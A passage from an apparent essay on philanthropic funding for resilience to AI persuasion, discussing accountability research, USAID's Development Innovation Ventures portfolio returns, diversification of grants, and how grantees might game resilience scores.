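Audits are a poor substitute for measured outcomes, though they may be the best check available when there are none. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that people judged better in simple tasks when they had to answer for their process instead of their results, but the advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. Working out how to stop AI persuasion is probably more like the complex tasks. In a ten-month geopolitical forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants, forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than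 those held accountable for their reasoning and effort. Their combined forecasts had an average error score of 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the other group, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

### Paying for tests and judging the whole portfolio

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a program the US aid agency USAID launched in 2010, paid for testing as part of its grantmaking. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports that DIV made 327 investments in 53 countries and funded over 150 randomized trials. DIV ended when the government dismantled USAID, and an independent nonprofit, the DIV Fund, took up the model in February 2026. According to the DIV Fund's *Test Bright Ideas Scale What Works*, grantees can get up to $200,000 for a pilot, up to $500,000 for a rigorous test and up to $1.5 million to expand. The larger grants are for ideas with better evidence, but an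 idea doesn't need strong evidence to get its first grant.

Most of the benefits came from a few grants. Duflo and Kremer (2023) write that nine of the 41 innovations DIV funded in its first two years reached more than a million people. Researchers could put a dollar value on the social benefits of five of these, which by 2019 came to $281 million, 17 times the cost of the entire portfolio. A board that judged each grant separately would have seen mostly modest results and failures.

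The estimate compares the benefits of a few successes with the cost of the whole portfolio, and NYU Abu Dhabi's *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021) describes the result as a lower bound on the return. The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) applies the same method to the fund's own investments. But these funds have a stake in the results. The Center for Global Development notes that Michael Kremer, who led the DIV evaluation, also co-founded DIV.

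The result is a lower bound only if the other grants did no net harm. A comment on the blog post *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* makes the general point that philanthropists, unlike gold prospectors, can get a negative result, because they can make a catastrophe more likely. A resilience program that taught people to distrust everything might do harm. If the lower figure in the example were −5 instead of 2, the program's average would fall to 7, and an expected-value funder would switch to the chokepoint. A funder using minimax regret would still put 50% into resilience.

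DIV's method also needs at least a few successes that someone can value in money, and work on resilience to persuasion has produced none so far. A foundation could copy DIV's tiers now, using discernment scores and persuasion experiments for the second stage, but it couldn't yet calculate a return on the portfolio.

The funder could still spread its money across different approaches. If it put $1 million into each of ten resilience programs with independent chances of success, there would be a 62% chance that together they would remove more risk than $10 million spent at the chokepoint. If all ten relied on the same untested idea and succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 40%. The average risk removed would be 112 units in both cases. Ten online games about misinformation would be much closer to the second case.

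### How a grantee could game a resilience score

Once funding depends on a resilience score, grantees will look for the cheapest way to raise the score, as Goodhart's law predicts. Suppose a foundation pays for each percentage point by which a program lowers belief in false headlines. A good course might cost £20 a person. A short video warning that the media lie about everything might cost £1 and lower belief in false headlines just as much by raising general distrust. The video would give the foundation more points for its money but could leave the public worse off.

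Paying for discernment instead would remove the reward for general distrust, but grantees could still teach to the test. Someone who normally gets 60% of headlines right would expect to get 12 right on a 20-headline test. If the trainer had used five of those headlines as examples in class and she remembered them all, she would expect to get 14 right, or 70%, even though her judgment hadn't improved.

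Fresh headlines would prevent this, but a grantee could still inflate the score in other ways. It could test people the day after the course, before they forget it, or leave out those who dropped out. If the score measured resistance to an AI persuader, the grantee could pick a weak AI or teach people to stop reading its messages. A government could raise its country's score by choosing test questions that count its own claims as true.

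A foundation can make most of these tricks harder by having outsiders choose the questions, keep them secret, and, several months later, test a random sample of everyone who enrolled. The test should also include honest advice, as the committee test would. Even then, the foundation should probably tie only a small part of the grant to the score, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests. It could use the rest of what it learns to decide which programs to test next. Grantees would also have less reason to hide a low score if their renewal didn't depend on it.
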